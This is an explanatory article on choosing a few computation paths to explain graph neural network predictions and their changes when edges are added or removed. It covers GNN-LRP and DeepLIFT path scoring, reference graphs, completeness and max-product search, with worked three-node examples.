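# Selecting computation paths to explain the predictions of graph neural networks

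## What a computation path is and why only a few are kept

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. The nodes might be atoms in a molecule, accounts on a social network or words in a parsed sentence. Depending on the task, the model predicts a label for one node, whether two nodes are linked, or a property of the whole graph. To make a prediction, it repeatedly updates each node's vector of numbers using the vectors of its neighbours. After a few rounds, a node's vector depends on features from nodes several edges away, which reached it by many routes. A person therefore cannot tell from the final numbers why a GNN labelled an account as fraudulent.

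Researchers have built various methods to explain why a GNN made a prediction. Most of them, including edge-mask explainers such as GNNExplainer, mark a few nodes or edges of the input graph as important. A smaller group assigns a share of the prediction to each path that information takes through the network, then shows the user a few of these paths. Choosing those few is hard because a GNN with only three layers can carry information to a single node along tens of thousands of paths.

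### From one layer to a computation graph

A GNN layer performs three operations at every node. It aggregates the vectors of the node's neighbours, usually by summing or averaging them. It multiplies the result by a matrix of weights that the model learned in training. Then it applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In notation close to that of Liu and Xie (2025), in *Explanations of GNN on Evolving Graphs via Axiomatic Layer Edges*, layer t computes for node J

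z_J^(t) = Σ_U a_UJ · h_U^(t−1) · θ^(t), and then h_J^(t) = ReLU(z_J^(t)).

Here U runs over the neighbours of J, a_UJ is the weight of the edge from U to J, θ^(t) is the layer's weight matrix, and h_U^(0) is the vector of input features of U. The last layer omits the ReLU. Most designs also add a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that the sum also includes J's own vector. Each layer moves information one hop, so a feature r hops away needs at least r layers to have any effect. *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (2026) identifies this coupling of depth and distance as basic to this kind of network.

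*Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (Liu, Zhang and Xie, 2022) uses a small example throughout. The initial graph, G0, has nodes J, K and L, each with a self-loop, and an edge between K and L. Adding an edge between J and K produces the graph G1. A two-layer GNN predicts a class for J.

We can trace that prediction on G1 backwards from the output. The final vector of J depends on the first-layer vectors of J and K. The first-layer vector of J depends in turn on the input features of J and K, and that of K on the input features of all three nodes. Drawing each dependency as an arrow gives the computation graph of J. It contains a separate copy of a node for every layer in which the node affects the output: three copies of J, two of K and one of L. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition, in which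 an arrow runs from the copy of node i in one layer to the copy of node j in the next if the input graph has an edge from i to j and j can still reach the output in the remaining layers. Arrows only lead to the next layer, so the computation graph has no cycles, even if the input graph does. Liu and colleagues draw the same graph as a tree with J at the root, repeating a node wherever it feeds more than one successor.

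Research on circuits inside neural networks, such as *MINAR* (2026), also uses the term "computation graph", but for a much more detailed graph of the connections between individual neurons.

### What counts as a path

In a model with T layers, a path is a sequence of T + 1 nodes (v_0, v_1, …, v_T), one for the input and one for each layer. Each of its T steps follows an edge of the graph or a self-loop, and the last node is the one whose output is being explained. Liu and colleagues call this a path, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) call it a walk in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, and Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call it a message flow in *FlowX*.

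On G0, only the path (J,J,J) ends at J, because J's only neighbour is itself. The new edge adds four more paths that end at J. Suppose each node has one input feature, with J = 1, K = 2 and L = 3, and all weights are 1. Every sum is then positive, so the ReLU changes nothing.

| Path | Route of the features | Adds to J's output |
|---|---|---|
| (J,J,J) | J's features stay at J through both layers | 1 |
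| (J,K,J) | J's features move to K, then back to J | 1 |
| (K,J,J) | K's features move to J, then stay there | 2 |
| (K,K,J) | K's features stay at K, then move to J | 2 |
| (L,K,J) | L's features move to K, then to J | 3 |

The output of J rises from 1 on G0 to 9 on G1, and the four new paths account for the whole increase of 8. Paths are the terms we get by multiplying out the nested sums of the layers. Once a ReLU sets some values to zero, the terms no longer separate as cleanly, and we need an attribution rule to decide how much of the output belongs to each path.

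The rows (K,J,J) and (K,K,J) show how a computation path differs from an ordinary path, which is a chain of edges in the input graph. Both rows follow the same ordinary path from K to J, but they are different computation paths because the first crosses the edge in layer one and the second in layer two. Schnake and colleagues emphasise this difference because a user can learn from it whether two nodes exchanged information early, when their vectors still held raw features, or late, when the vectors already summarised a neighbourhood.

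An edge is a smaller unit than a path, and many paths can share one. All four new paths cross from K to J, three of them in the second layer. Gui and colleagues call an edge at one layer a layer edge, and a graph with |E| edges has |E| × T of them. A subgraph is a set of edges without order or layers. Four of the five paths in the table use only the edge J–K and the self-loops of J and K, so someone who sees only the subgraph made of these edges cannot tell which of the four contributed to the prediction.

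### Altered paths

The four new paths are altered paths because each contains at least one edge that exists in only one of the two graphs. Deleting J–K from G1 would alter the same four paths by removing them. When a change both adds and deletes edges, *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs* (Liu, Zhang and Xie, 2024) uses every path that exists in only one of the two graphs.

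That definition assumes that surviving edges keep their weights, but in some GNNs they don't. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a very common design, divides the weight of each edge by the square root of the product of its two endpoints' degrees, counting self-loops. Adding J–K raises the degree of J from 1 to 2, so the weight of J's self-loop falls from 1 to 1/2. The product of weights along (J,J,J) therefore falls from 1 to 1/4, even though no edge on that path is new. Liu and Xie use a wider definition, which counts a path as altered if the weight of any layer edge on it differs between G0 and G1.

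### How many paths there are

If every node has d neighbours and a self-loop, each step backwards from the output has d + 1 choices, so a model with T layers has (d + 1)^T paths into a single node. With 30 neighbours, two layers give 961 paths, three give 29,791 and four give 923,521. In the datasets of Liu and colleagues, the PubMed graph has 2.24 edges per node and the Amazon-C graph has 41.77. If every node had the average degree, a two-layer model would have about 10 paths per prediction on PubMed and about 1,800 on Amazon-C.

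Considering only altered paths reduces the number to examine, but many can remain. In the two-layer example, every neighbour of K now reaches J through K, as does K itself through its self-loop, and (K,J,J) adds one more path. If K has d_K neighbours after the change, the single new edge alters d_K + 2 paths, which is 4 if K has two neighbours and 502 if K is a popular account with 500. Predictions about a whole graph involve even more paths, because the model typically averages over all nodes and the paths into every node count.

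Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, count every possible sequence of nodes, M^(T+1) in total for a graph with M nodes and a model with T layers. For their simulated epidemic of 1,000 people and a four-layer model, the count is 10^15. They estimate that scoring all of these paths would take more than 10^11 seconds, or over three thousand years. In a sparse graph, most of these sequences use edges that do not exist, so the count overstates the number of real paths, but that number still grows exponentially with depth.

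### Logits, probabilities and divergence

The final layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

Pr_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Liu and Xie illustrate a change of prediction with logits that go from [1, 2, 3] on G0 to [3, 2, 1] on G1. The exponentials of 1, 2 and 3 are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum, 30.19, gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 on G0. On G1 the order of the probabilities is reversed, so the predicted class changes from the third to the first.

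A common way to put a size on such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights the log-ratio of new to old probability by the new probability and adds up the results over the classes:

KL(Pr(G1) ‖ Pr(G0)) = Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · ln[Pr_j(G1) / Pr_j(G0)].

In the example, the log-ratios are 2, 0 and −2, and the divergence is 0.665 × 2 − 0.090 × 2 = 1.15. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping them generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

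Comparing only the probabilities of the winning classes can miss a changed prediction, as Liu and colleagues show in their 2022 paper. If the probabilities move from [0.5, 0.2, 0.3] to [0.3, 0.2, 0.5], the prediction flips from the first class to the third, but the winning probability is 0.5 both times, so the log-ratio is zero. The KL divergence is about 0.10. Looking at a single logit has a related weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit changes that logit but none of the probabilities.

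### Why this output, and why it changed

People may ask why a GNN gave a particular output on a fixed graph, or why its output changed when the graph changed from G0 to G1, for example because users posted new reviews or a chemist modified a molecule. The first question can be treated as a case of the second in which G0 is an empty graph. Liu and colleagues prove that the path scores of Schnake and colleagues are a special case of their own when G0 is empty.

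The answers are still not interchangeable. In the table above, (J,J,J) contributes to J's output of 9 on G1 but not to the rise from 1 to 9. Liu and Xie criticize earlier methods because contributions that add up to the difference between an empty graph and G1 need not account for the difference between G0 and G1.

Paths can resolve ambiguities that highlighted edges leave. Gui and colleagues imagine a city that wants to relieve a congested crossroads by building an overpass. An edge-based explanation highlights two roads into the crossroads and two roads out as responsible for the congestion. Traffic from the first road could be taking either exit, and each possibility calls for a different overpass. A path-based explanation shows which road in connects to which road out.

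Xiong and colleagues illustrate the same point with a trained model. They simulated an infection spreading through a random contact network for four time steps and trained a GNN to predict who would end up infected. One person could have been infected through only three chains, and the three highest-scoring paths for that person were those chains. A gradient-based method that ranked nodes and edges missed them in its top ten of each. This is a single case, and the task suits path explanations because the simulated infection travels along chains. The benefit also depends on the model's depth. In a one-layer model every path is a single edge, so explaining a prediction by paths is the same as explaining it by edges.

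According to Liu and Xie, the full set of altered paths explains a change with perfect fidelity, since nothing else in the computation differs, but it is also the least readable explanation available. To follow a path, a person has to keep track of what each layer aggregated and transformed. Liu and Xie expect this to cause "cognitive overload" even among people who design GNNs, especially where nodes have many neighbours. Input edges are easier to read because they often correspond to something a user recognises, such as a reply or a chemical bond, but they show little about how the model used it. Paths also take a lot of computation, since the procedure of Schnake and colleagues, in its basic form, needs a separate forward and backward pass through the network for every path.

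### The selection problem

Hence the wish to keep only a few. Suppose that m paths are candidates and that each path p has a contribution C_p, a vector with one entry per class. Suppose too that the contributions are complete, meaning that all m of them add up to the quantity under explanation. For a change from G0 to G1 this gives z(G1) = z(G0) + Σ_p C_p. The task is to choose a set S of n paths, with n much smaller than m, so that the distribution

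softmax(z(G0) + Σ_{p in S} C_p)

comes as close as possible to Pr(G1), for instance in KL divergence. For a fixed graph, the logits of the empty graph take the place of z(G0). The number n is the budget of the explanation, and the user sets it according to how much they are willing to read.

With a budget of two, Liu and colleagues give {(K,J,J), (L,K,J)} as a possible choice for the three-node example. According to the table, these two paths raise J's output from 1 to 6, out of a full rise to 9. There are only six possible pairs, so one can check them all by hand. With 29,791 paths and a budget of five, there are about 2 × 10^20 possible sets, too many for any practical method to try each one.

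## How each path gets its score

Each candidate path needs a contribution C_p before we can choose a small set of paths. If no ReLU sets a value to zero, we can read the contributions off the multiplied-out sums. This fails in the three-node example if we change the features to J = −1, K = 3 and L = −1. All weights stay at 1, every node adds its own value to those of its neighbours, and a ReLU follows layer 1 only. As before, G0 has the edge K–L, and G1 adds J–K.

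| Value | On G0 | On G1 |
|---|---|---|
| J in layer 1, before the ReLU | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| J in layer 1, after the ReLU | 0 | 2 |
| K in layer 1, before the ReLU | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 |
| K in layer 1, after the ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Output of J | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The output rises by 3. On G1 neither J nor K is negative before the ReLU, so we can still multiply out the sums. The terms for the four altered paths are 3 for (K,J,J), −1 for (J,K,J), 3 for (K,K,J) and −1 for (L,K,J). They add up to 4, one more than the actual rise. The missing −1 belongs to (J,J,J), a path with no new edge. The ReLU blocked this path on G0 but lets it through on G1, because K's features have raised J above zero. An attribution rule must assign that −1 to a path, and the two main rules for scoring paths assign it differently.

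### Relevance propagation on a fixed graph

Schnake and colleagues designed GNN-LRP to explain one prediction on one graph. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for ordinary neural networks that passes the output back layer by layer to the inputs. The amount passed back is called "relevance", and the relevance that arrives at the start of a path is that path's contribution.

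At every step the method divides the relevance of a neuron among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them sent. A neuron here is one entry of a node's vector, and lower-case letters stand for the neurons of the node with the same capital. For a step of the path from node U to node V in a GCN, the rule is

R_u = Σ_{v in V} [ a_UV · h_u · θ̂_uv / Σ_{U'} Σ_{u' in U'} a_U'V · h_u' · θ̂_u'v ] · R_v.

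The numerator is the message from neuron u to neuron v. The denominator is the total that v received from all neighbours of V. The hat on θ marks a slightly modified weight, explained below. Ordinary LRP would also add up the relevance that comes back to U from every node U sent messages to. GNN-LRP keeps only the relevance that comes back from V, the next node on the path, so the result is a score for one path.

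Xiong and colleagues collect the fractions for one step into a matrix P, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving neuron. The score of a path is then a product of matrices, one per layer:

R_p = 1ᵀ · P^(1) · P^(2) ⋯ P^(T) · r.

The vector r holds the logit being explained, and 1ᵀ sums the relevance over the input features of the first node. In the three-node example, every node has one feature, so each matrix is a single number. On G1, J contributes 2 and K contributes 1 to the output of 3, so the fractions for the last layer are 2/3 and 1/3. J's layer-1 value of 2 is the sum of 3 from K and −1 from J itself, so the fractions are 3/2 and −1/2. The path (K,J,J) scores 3/2 × 2/3 × 3 = 3, and (J,J,J) scores −1/2 × 2/3 × 3 = −1. The same calculation gives −1 for (J,K,J), 3 for (K,K,J) and −1 for (L,K,J). The five scores sum to 3, the output on G1.

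With larger vectors, the matrix product sums over every way of choosing one neuron at each node of the path. The Cora citation graph has 1,433 features per node, so in a two-layer model with 16 hidden neurons, the score of a single path for each class is a sum of as many as 22,928 products.

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) compares this structure to a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. The fractions for each receiving neuron add up to 1, as transition probabilities do, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed back. Unlike probabilities, the fractions can be negative or, like the 3/2 above, greater than 1. Because of the resemblance, algorithms developed for Markov chains can find high-scoring paths without scoring all of them.

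### What gamma does

The modified weight in the rule is θ̂ = θ + γ · max(0, θ), where the user sets γ to zero or a positive number. A larger γ gives positive weights more influence on how the method divides the relevance. Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 because it received 10 through a weight of 1 and −9 through a weight of −1. The relevances of the two senders always add up to 1. With γ = 0, they are 10 and −9, both much larger in magnitude than the neuron's value. With γ = 1, the positive message counts as 20, the total becomes 11, and the relevances are 1.82 and −0.82. As γ grows further, they approach 1 and 0.

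γ dampens the large scores of opposite sign that arise when messages nearly cancel, and it makes negative scores rarer. Xiong and colleagues found that with γ of at least 0.2, more than half of the neuron-level paths with the largest absolute scores were positive. However, a message that did lower the output gets a less negative score than the network's arithmetic would give it. In the three-node example, γ has no effect because all weights are 1 and the factor 1 + γ cancels from the fractions.

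Schnake and colleagues tested the benefit of a positive γ by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order set by the scores and averaging the model's output along the way. A higher average is better. On synthetic graphs with a GCN, GNN-LRP averaged 2.72 and its γ = 0 version 1.86. On VGG-16, an image classifier that they treated as a GNN on a grid of pixels, the averages were 14.04 and 12.03. For a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, they were nearly equal, at 20.05 and 19.95. These results favour a positive γ in at least some models, but they are only indirect evidence about the scores of single paths. The test adds whole nodes and uses sums of path scores to pick them, so errors in single scores could cancel.

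Their derivation of the rule also assumes that activations are never negative. This holds after a ReLU, but input features can be negative, as they are for J and L. Multiplying a negative feature by a positive weight gives a negative message, so increasing the weight makes that message more negative instead of favouring positive messages.

### Where the gamma-zero scores come from

With γ = 0 the scores have a cleaner justification. Schnake and colleagues treat the output as a function of the edge weights and expand it as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a reference point using its derivatives there. On G1 the output of J is

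a_JJ · (−a_JJ + 3a_KJ) + a_KJ · (−a_JK + 3a_KK − a_LK).

Every term contains two edge weights, one for each layer. If we multiply all edge weights by a small positive number s, the output shrinks by a factor of s², and the same ReLUs stay active. Schnake and colleagues prove that when the reference is the same graph with its edge weights scaled towards zero, the expansion contains only products of T edge weights, where T is the number of layers. We can then split these terms by path. They call the resulting method GNN-GI because it repeatedly multiplies a gradient by an input.

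The proof requires a network whose output scales in this way. Constant bias terms break the scaling, so part of the prediction is not assigned to any path. Gradients are also noisy in deep networks, which is another reason Schnake and colleagues prefer LRP with a positive γ. They justify that version layer by layer, rather than with a single formula like the Taylor series, and assume that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. They also considered a rule that treats the edge between two nodes as one unit, without breaking it down into connections between neurons. They set it aside because the relevance lost this product form after one layer, so their argument could not continue to the next.

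### DeepLIFT for a change between two graphs

GNN-LRP gives (J,J,J) a score of −1 even though nothing on that path is new. This is reasonable for explaining the output of 3 on G1, but awkward for explaining the rise from 0 to 3 if the candidates are the altered paths, because their scores add up to 4 rather than 3. Liu and colleagues address this by adapting DeepLIFT, a method that Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje published in 2017 for ordinary neural networks.

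DeepLIFT explains each neuron's difference from a reference value, Δh = h − h(0), where h is the current activation and h(0) is the activation under some reference input. The contributions of a neuron's inputs must add up to that neuron's difference. Dividing an input's contribution by the input's own difference gives a multiplier, which works like a slope. For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight θ. For a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δh/Δz, the change after the ReLU divided by the change before it. The product of the multipliers along a chain of neurons gives the effect of the first neuron on the last.

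The Rescale rule is easiest to see at J. Its value before the ReLU moves from −1 on G0 to 2 on G1, a change of 3. Its value after the ReLU moves from 0 to 2, a change of 2. Dividing the second change by the first gives a multiplier of 2/3. The ordinary gradient would be 0 on G0, where the ReLU's input is negative, and 1 on G1, where it is positive. The multiplier is the average slope over the move from −1 to 2, the first third of which lies below zero.

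We cannot apply DeepLIFT directly to a change of edges. The node features are the same on G0 and G1, so every difference at the input layer is zero, and multiplying by zero would give every path a score of zero. Liu and colleagues solve this with a reference that depends on the path. Let t̄ be the layer at which the path crosses a new edge for the last time before it reaches the output. Along this path the differences are

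Δh^(t) = h^(t)(G1) − h^(t)(G0) for t ≥ t̄, and Δh^(t) = h^(t)(G1) for t < t̄,

and likewise for z. Above the new edge, the method compares each neuron with its own value on G0. Below it, the comparison is with zero, because on G0 nothing could travel from there to the output along this path.

This is why only the altered edge nearest the output matters. The path (J,K,J) crosses the new edge twice, from J to K in layer 1 and from K back to J in layer 2. The second crossing was impossible on G0, so whatever K held in layer 1 did not reach J, whether or not the first crossing was possible.

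We have to compare with zero even for nodes that had a value on G0. K's layer-1 value fell from 2 to 1 when J's negative features reached it, but J received nothing from K on G0, so J's input from K rose from 0 to 1. If we compared K with its old value, the paths through K would together contribute −1, and the total for J would be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 3.

For one class, the contribution of a path is

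C_p = Σ h^(0) · θ^(1) · (Δh^(1)/Δz^(1)) · θ^(2) ⋯ (Δh^(T−1)/Δz^(T−1)) · θ^(T),

where the sum runs over the neurons at each node of the path. The product starts from the full input feature because the input layer always lies below the altered edge. In the three-node example the sum has a single term.

| Path | Altered edge nearest the output | Feature × weight × multiplier × weight | Contribution |
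|---|---|---|---|
| (K,J,J) | K to J in layer 1 | 3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 | 2 |
| (J,K,J) | K to J in layer 2 | −1 × 1 × 1/1 × 1 | −1 |
| (K,K,J) | K to J in layer 2 | 3 × 1 × 1/1 × 1 | 3 |
| (L,K,J) | K to J in layer 2 | −1 × 1 × 1/1 × 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 3, the increase in the output. The path (J,J,J) has a contribution of 0. Its −1 is assigned to the path (K,J,J) instead, which lowers that path's contribution from 3 to 2, because part of K's message was needed to raise J from −1 to zero.

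In a real model, many paths share their last steps, as (J,K,J) and (K,K,J) do here. Their multipliers are the same from the shared node onwards, so a program can reuse them. Liu and colleagues note that this speeds up the calculation on dense graphs, which have the most paths.

### GNN-LRP as the case of an empty reference graph

Liu and colleagues prove that their scores become those of GNN-LRP with γ = 0 if the reference is an empty graph. With nothing arriving anywhere, every reference value is zero, and each difference from reference is simply the current value. The multiplier of a ReLU turns from Δh/Δz into h/z. For a two-layer path with one neuron per node, the DeepLIFT score is

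h^(0) · θ^(1) · (h^(1)/z^(1)) · θ^(2).

GNN-LRP starts from the logit z^(2) and multiplies it by one fraction per layer:

(h^(0) · θ^(1)/z^(1)) · (h^(1) · θ^(2)/z^(2)) · z^(2).

The two factors z^(2) cancel, leaving the same product. The general proof repeats this cancellation for every layer and sums over the neurons. For (K,J,J), the first formula gives 3 × 1 × 2/2 × 1 = 3, which matches its GNN-LRP score.

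The "empty" reference graph must have no self-loops either. If J kept its self-loop in the reference graph, its reference value before the ReLU would be −1 instead of 0, the multiplier would again be 2/3, and (K,J,J) would score 2. The theorem also does not extend to a positive γ, because DeepLIFT multiplies by the original weights and has no equivalent of the modified ones.

### Removed edges

A path with a removed edge exists on G0 but not on G1. For such a path, Liu and colleagues swap the two graphs, so that the removed edge becomes an added one. They then compute the contribution as above and reverse its sign. If we delete J–K from G1, the output of J falls from 3 to 0. The contributions become −2 for (K,J,J), 1 for (J,K,J), −3 for (K,K,J) and 1 for (L,K,J), which add up to −3.

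When a change adds some edges and removes others, no altered path contains both an added and a removed edge, since such a path would exist in neither graph. The multiplier Δh/Δz is the same in both directions because swapping the graphs changes the sign of both Δh and Δz. We can therefore add the contributions of new and vanished paths.

In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues left this mixed case for future work. They tested whether the contributions add up to the total change by adding or deleting random edges in two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, and using GNNs with random parameters. For three models of different depths, the contributions added up to the change in the logits to within 0.00001 for every node they checked. This is good evidence that the contributions sum as the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show whether the individual scores are sensible.

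### What completeness guarantees

The selection problem depends on completeness, which means that the contributions of all paths sum to the change in logits from G0 to G1. If we add only some of the contributions to the logits on G0, the remaining difference from the logits on G1 equals the sum of the contributions left out. Without completeness, a selected set could miss the new prediction because the contributions don't account for the full change in logits, and no choice of paths would fix this.

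The property depends on the model as well as the rule, so Liu and colleagues use plain sums for aggregation to make it hold. In a standard GCN, the weights of old edges change too, so the new paths alone do not account for the whole change. Biases also break the property. A bias cancels out where the method compares a neuron with its own value on G0, but below the altered edge the method compares the neuron with zero, so no path receives the share of the neuron's value that came from the bias.

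Even where completeness holds exactly, it constrains the scores very little, because it gives only one equation per class and there may be thousands of paths. Giving each of the four altered paths 0.75 would satisfy it, and so would giving 3 to (K,J,J) and 0 to the rest. More plausible scorings also differ from one another. Liu and colleagues allow any reference graph and define a path's contribution to a change as its score on G1 minus its score on G0, both measured from that reference. With G0 as the reference, this gives the DeepLIFT scores above. With an empty graph as the reference, it amounts to running GNN-LRP on both graphs and subtracting, which they suggest as a faster substitute. In our example the subtraction changes nothing, because the closed ReLU makes the only path score on G0 zero.

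| Path | Reference G0 | Empty reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| (J,J,J) | 0 | −1 |
| (K,J,J) | 2 | 3 |
| (J,K,J) | −1 | −1 |
| (K,K,J) | 3 | 3 |
| (L,K,J) | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

Both columns are complete, and an experiment on G1 supports each of them. If we block K's message to J in layer 1, the output falls from 3 to 1, which matches the 2 for (K,J,J) under reference G0. If we block J's message to itself in layer 1, the output rises from 3 to 4, which matches the −1 for (J,J,J) under the empty reference. Reference G0 suits the altered-path problem better because it assigns nothing to unaltered paths, but only the empty reference shows that J's own features have begun to lower the output.

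The choice of rule affects the scores even when the reference is fixed. With an empty reference graph, the rule has to divide J's layer-1 value of 2 between K's message of 3 and J's own message of −1. GNN-LRP assigns them 3 and −1. A Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the two messages could arrive, assigns them 2.5 and −0.5.

A path's contribution also need not match the effect that path would have alone. If we start from G0 and add only (L,K,J), K holds only the −1 from L, the ReLU sets it to zero, and J's output stays at 0. The contribution of −1 is correct only when (K,K,J) is also present, because the 3 from that path keeps K's value above zero.

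### Which reference to use

Researchers have argued about references mostly in connection with Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method that is also complete. It moves the input in a straight line from a reference x′ to its actual value x and averages the gradient on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

For a single ReLU, this average equals the Rescale rule's multiplier, which is 2/3 for J. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradients. The reference affects both, because it determines how far each input has moved and which region of the model the gradients come from. An input that equals its reference value always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. DeepLIFT has the same property, which is why Liu and colleagues had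 to change the reference for nodes below the altered edge.

The usual all-zero reference is disputed for graphs. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, call the choice of reference an open problem. They consider zero ill-posed because a graph is discrete and has no straight line from zero to the actual input. They use another node as the reference, as far as possible from the node being explained, and accumulate gradients along the shortest paths between the two. These are paths in the input graph, not computation paths, and the method scores node features.

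Experiments by Simpson and colleagues show how much the reference can matter. The researchers zeroed the features of the nodes that each method marked as important and measured how far the prediction fell. On a synthetic dataset built around house-shaped patterns, in which dissimilar nodes tend to connect, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored −0.040 with a zero reference and 0.034 when the reference was the input plus random noise. The negative score means that hiding the nodes marked as important made the prediction stronger. The researchers' own method scored 0.056. It also scored higher than the others on the real graphs Citeseer and PubMed, but on Cora the noisy reference scored 0.001 higher. The differences are small. The test also represents a missing node by zero features, although Simpson and colleagues reject zero as a reference.

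Their method also lacks ordinary completeness. When several shortest chains connect the two nodes, the total counts the difference between the predictions at the two ends once for each chain. Simpson and colleagues call this path-wise completeness, and it reduces to ordinary completeness when there is only one chain. It would be a serious drawback for choosing paths under a budget, because the total would depend on how many shortest chains the graph contains.

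*WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, defends a reference in which all node and edge features are zero, because given this input, each of the benchmark's 14 networks predicts that its target pattern is absent. Checking the prediction is more useful than checking whether a straight line exists, since a reference is meant to stand for a neutral prediction. An empty graph passes this test in a GNN without biases, where every logit is zero and softmax gives all classes the same probability. With biases, the model may favour one class even on an empty graph, and the scores then explain a departure from that prediction. *FRInGe* (2026), whose method is not specific to graphs, goes further and defines the reference as a predicted distribution instead of an input.

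"Without the edge" can also mean different things. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a gate on each edge, which opens gradually from 0 to 1. One version places the gate before the GCN computes its degree-based weights, so closing it also changes the weights of the remaining edges. Another places the gate on the message, after the weights are fixed. If the three-node model were a GCN, closing the gate on J–K would raise the weight of J's self-loop from 1/2 to 1 in the first version and leave it at 1/2 in the second. Each version satisfies its own completeness equation, up to numerical error, but the two can rank the edges differently. The two versions are equivalent for the plain sums that Liu and colleagues use, because no weight there depends on degree.

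There is less freedom in choosing the reference when a user asks about a change. If they ask why the prediction changed when J–K appeared, the reference is G0, even if its prediction isn't neutral. For a single prediction on a fixed graph, no G0 is given, so whoever runs the method has to choose a reference. In the three-node example, that choice determines whether (K,J,J) ties with (K,K,J) for the highest score or comes second to it.

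## Taking the top-ranked paths

The simplest way to choose n paths is top-ranked selection, which scores each candidate separately and keeps the n with the highest scores. Each path's contribution has one entry per class, so the user first picks a class, usually the predicted one, and compares the entries for it. In the first version of the three-node example, where J, K and L have the features 1, 2 and 3, GNN-LRP gives (L,K,J) the highest score, so top-ranked selection with n = 1 chooses that path.

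When some scores are negative, the user also has to choose between ranking by signed score, which keeps the paths that raised the logit most, and ranking by absolute score, which keeps the paths that moved it most in either direction.

Ranking paths by signed score or by absolute score can produce very different explanations. Xiong and colleagues explained why a model classified the molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine as mutagenic. The ten paths with the highest signed scores covered an amino group attached to a ring of carbon atoms, a structure known to cause mutations. The full set of paths also included carbon atoms that counted against the prediction, but the top ten left these out. Ranking by absolute score can instead put negative paths first. BA-2motif is a synthetic dataset in which a model has to tell whether a random graph has a house or a circle attached to it. In one of its graphs,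 the top 64 neuron-level paths by absolute score, each specifying one neuron at each node, were all negative.

### Finding the best path without listing them all

Ranking paths seems to require scoring every one. A BA-2motif graph has only 25 nodes, but a three-layer model has 25⁴ = 390,625 possible node sequences on it. Exhaustive GNN-LRP took 15.9 seconds on a laptop processor.

A path's score is a product with one factor per step, which lets Xiong and colleagues avoid listing every path. Many paths share their last steps, so a program can find the best way to finish from each node once and reuse it for every path that arrives there.

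In the three-node example, J's output is 9. K supplied 6 of it and J supplied 3, so relevance of 6 reaches K in layer 1 and 3 reaches J. L supplied half of K's layer-1 value and has no edge to J, so the best path from L scores 1/2 × 6 = 3. A path from K can go through J, for 2/3 × 3 = 2, or stay at K before moving to J, for 1/3 × 6 = 2. The best path from J scores 1. The highest-scoring path is therefore (L,K,J). Finding the top path this way saves no work when there are only five paths, but as layers are added, the work grows in proportion to their number while the number of paths grows exponentially.

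The procedure is called the max-product algorithm, and Andrew Viterbi's 1967 work on decoding error-correcting codes is its classic source. The version for neuron-level paths is EMP-neu, short for exact max-product search for neuron-level walks. It starts at the output and computes, for every neuron u in the layer below,

μ^(t−1)(u) = max_v |P^(t)_uv| · μ^(t)(v).

Here v runs over all neurons in layer t, and P^(t)_uv is the fraction of v's value that came from u. The program also stores the v that gives the maximum. After the last step, it picks the input neuron with the largest μ and follows the stored choices back up to the output.

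EMP-neu ranks paths by absolute score because the shortcut fails with negative factors. If the rest of a path can contribute a factor of 5 or −5, a path that arrives with a factor of −1 scores higher with the −5. To get n positive paths, a user runs EMP-neu until it has found that many and discards the negative ones. Xiong and colleagues expect this to take fewer than 2n paths with γ of at least 0.2, but in the BA-2motif graph above, the first positive path came 65th. To find only the single best path, a program could instead handle negative factors directly by storing the largest and smallest signed values at each neuron.

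### The second path and the ones after it

To find the second-best path, EMP-neu groups the remaining paths by where they first differ from the best path, counting from the input. Paths in the first group start at a different neuron, those in the second start at the same neuron but differ in layer 1, and so on. Every remaining path belongs to exactly one group, so the best path across all the groups is the second best overall. EMP-neu then splits that path's group in the same way to find the third.

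After (L,K,J) ranks first in the example, every other path starts at J or K, because a path from L can reach J only through K. The highest score among these paths is 2, and suppose the program picks (K,J,J), which has that score. The remaining paths either start at J, with a best score of 1, or start at K but do not go to J next. The only path in the second group is (K,K,J), which scores 2 and comes third.

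The splits are cheap because the best way to finish from each neuron is already in memory. In each group, the program has to make a new choice only at the point of departure. With M nodes, at most N neurons per node, T layers and k paths, the number of steps grows as

T·M²·N² + k·T²·M·N.

The first term covers the sweep from output to input, and the second covers the splitting. Repeating the sweep for every group would take about k·T²·M²·N² operations.

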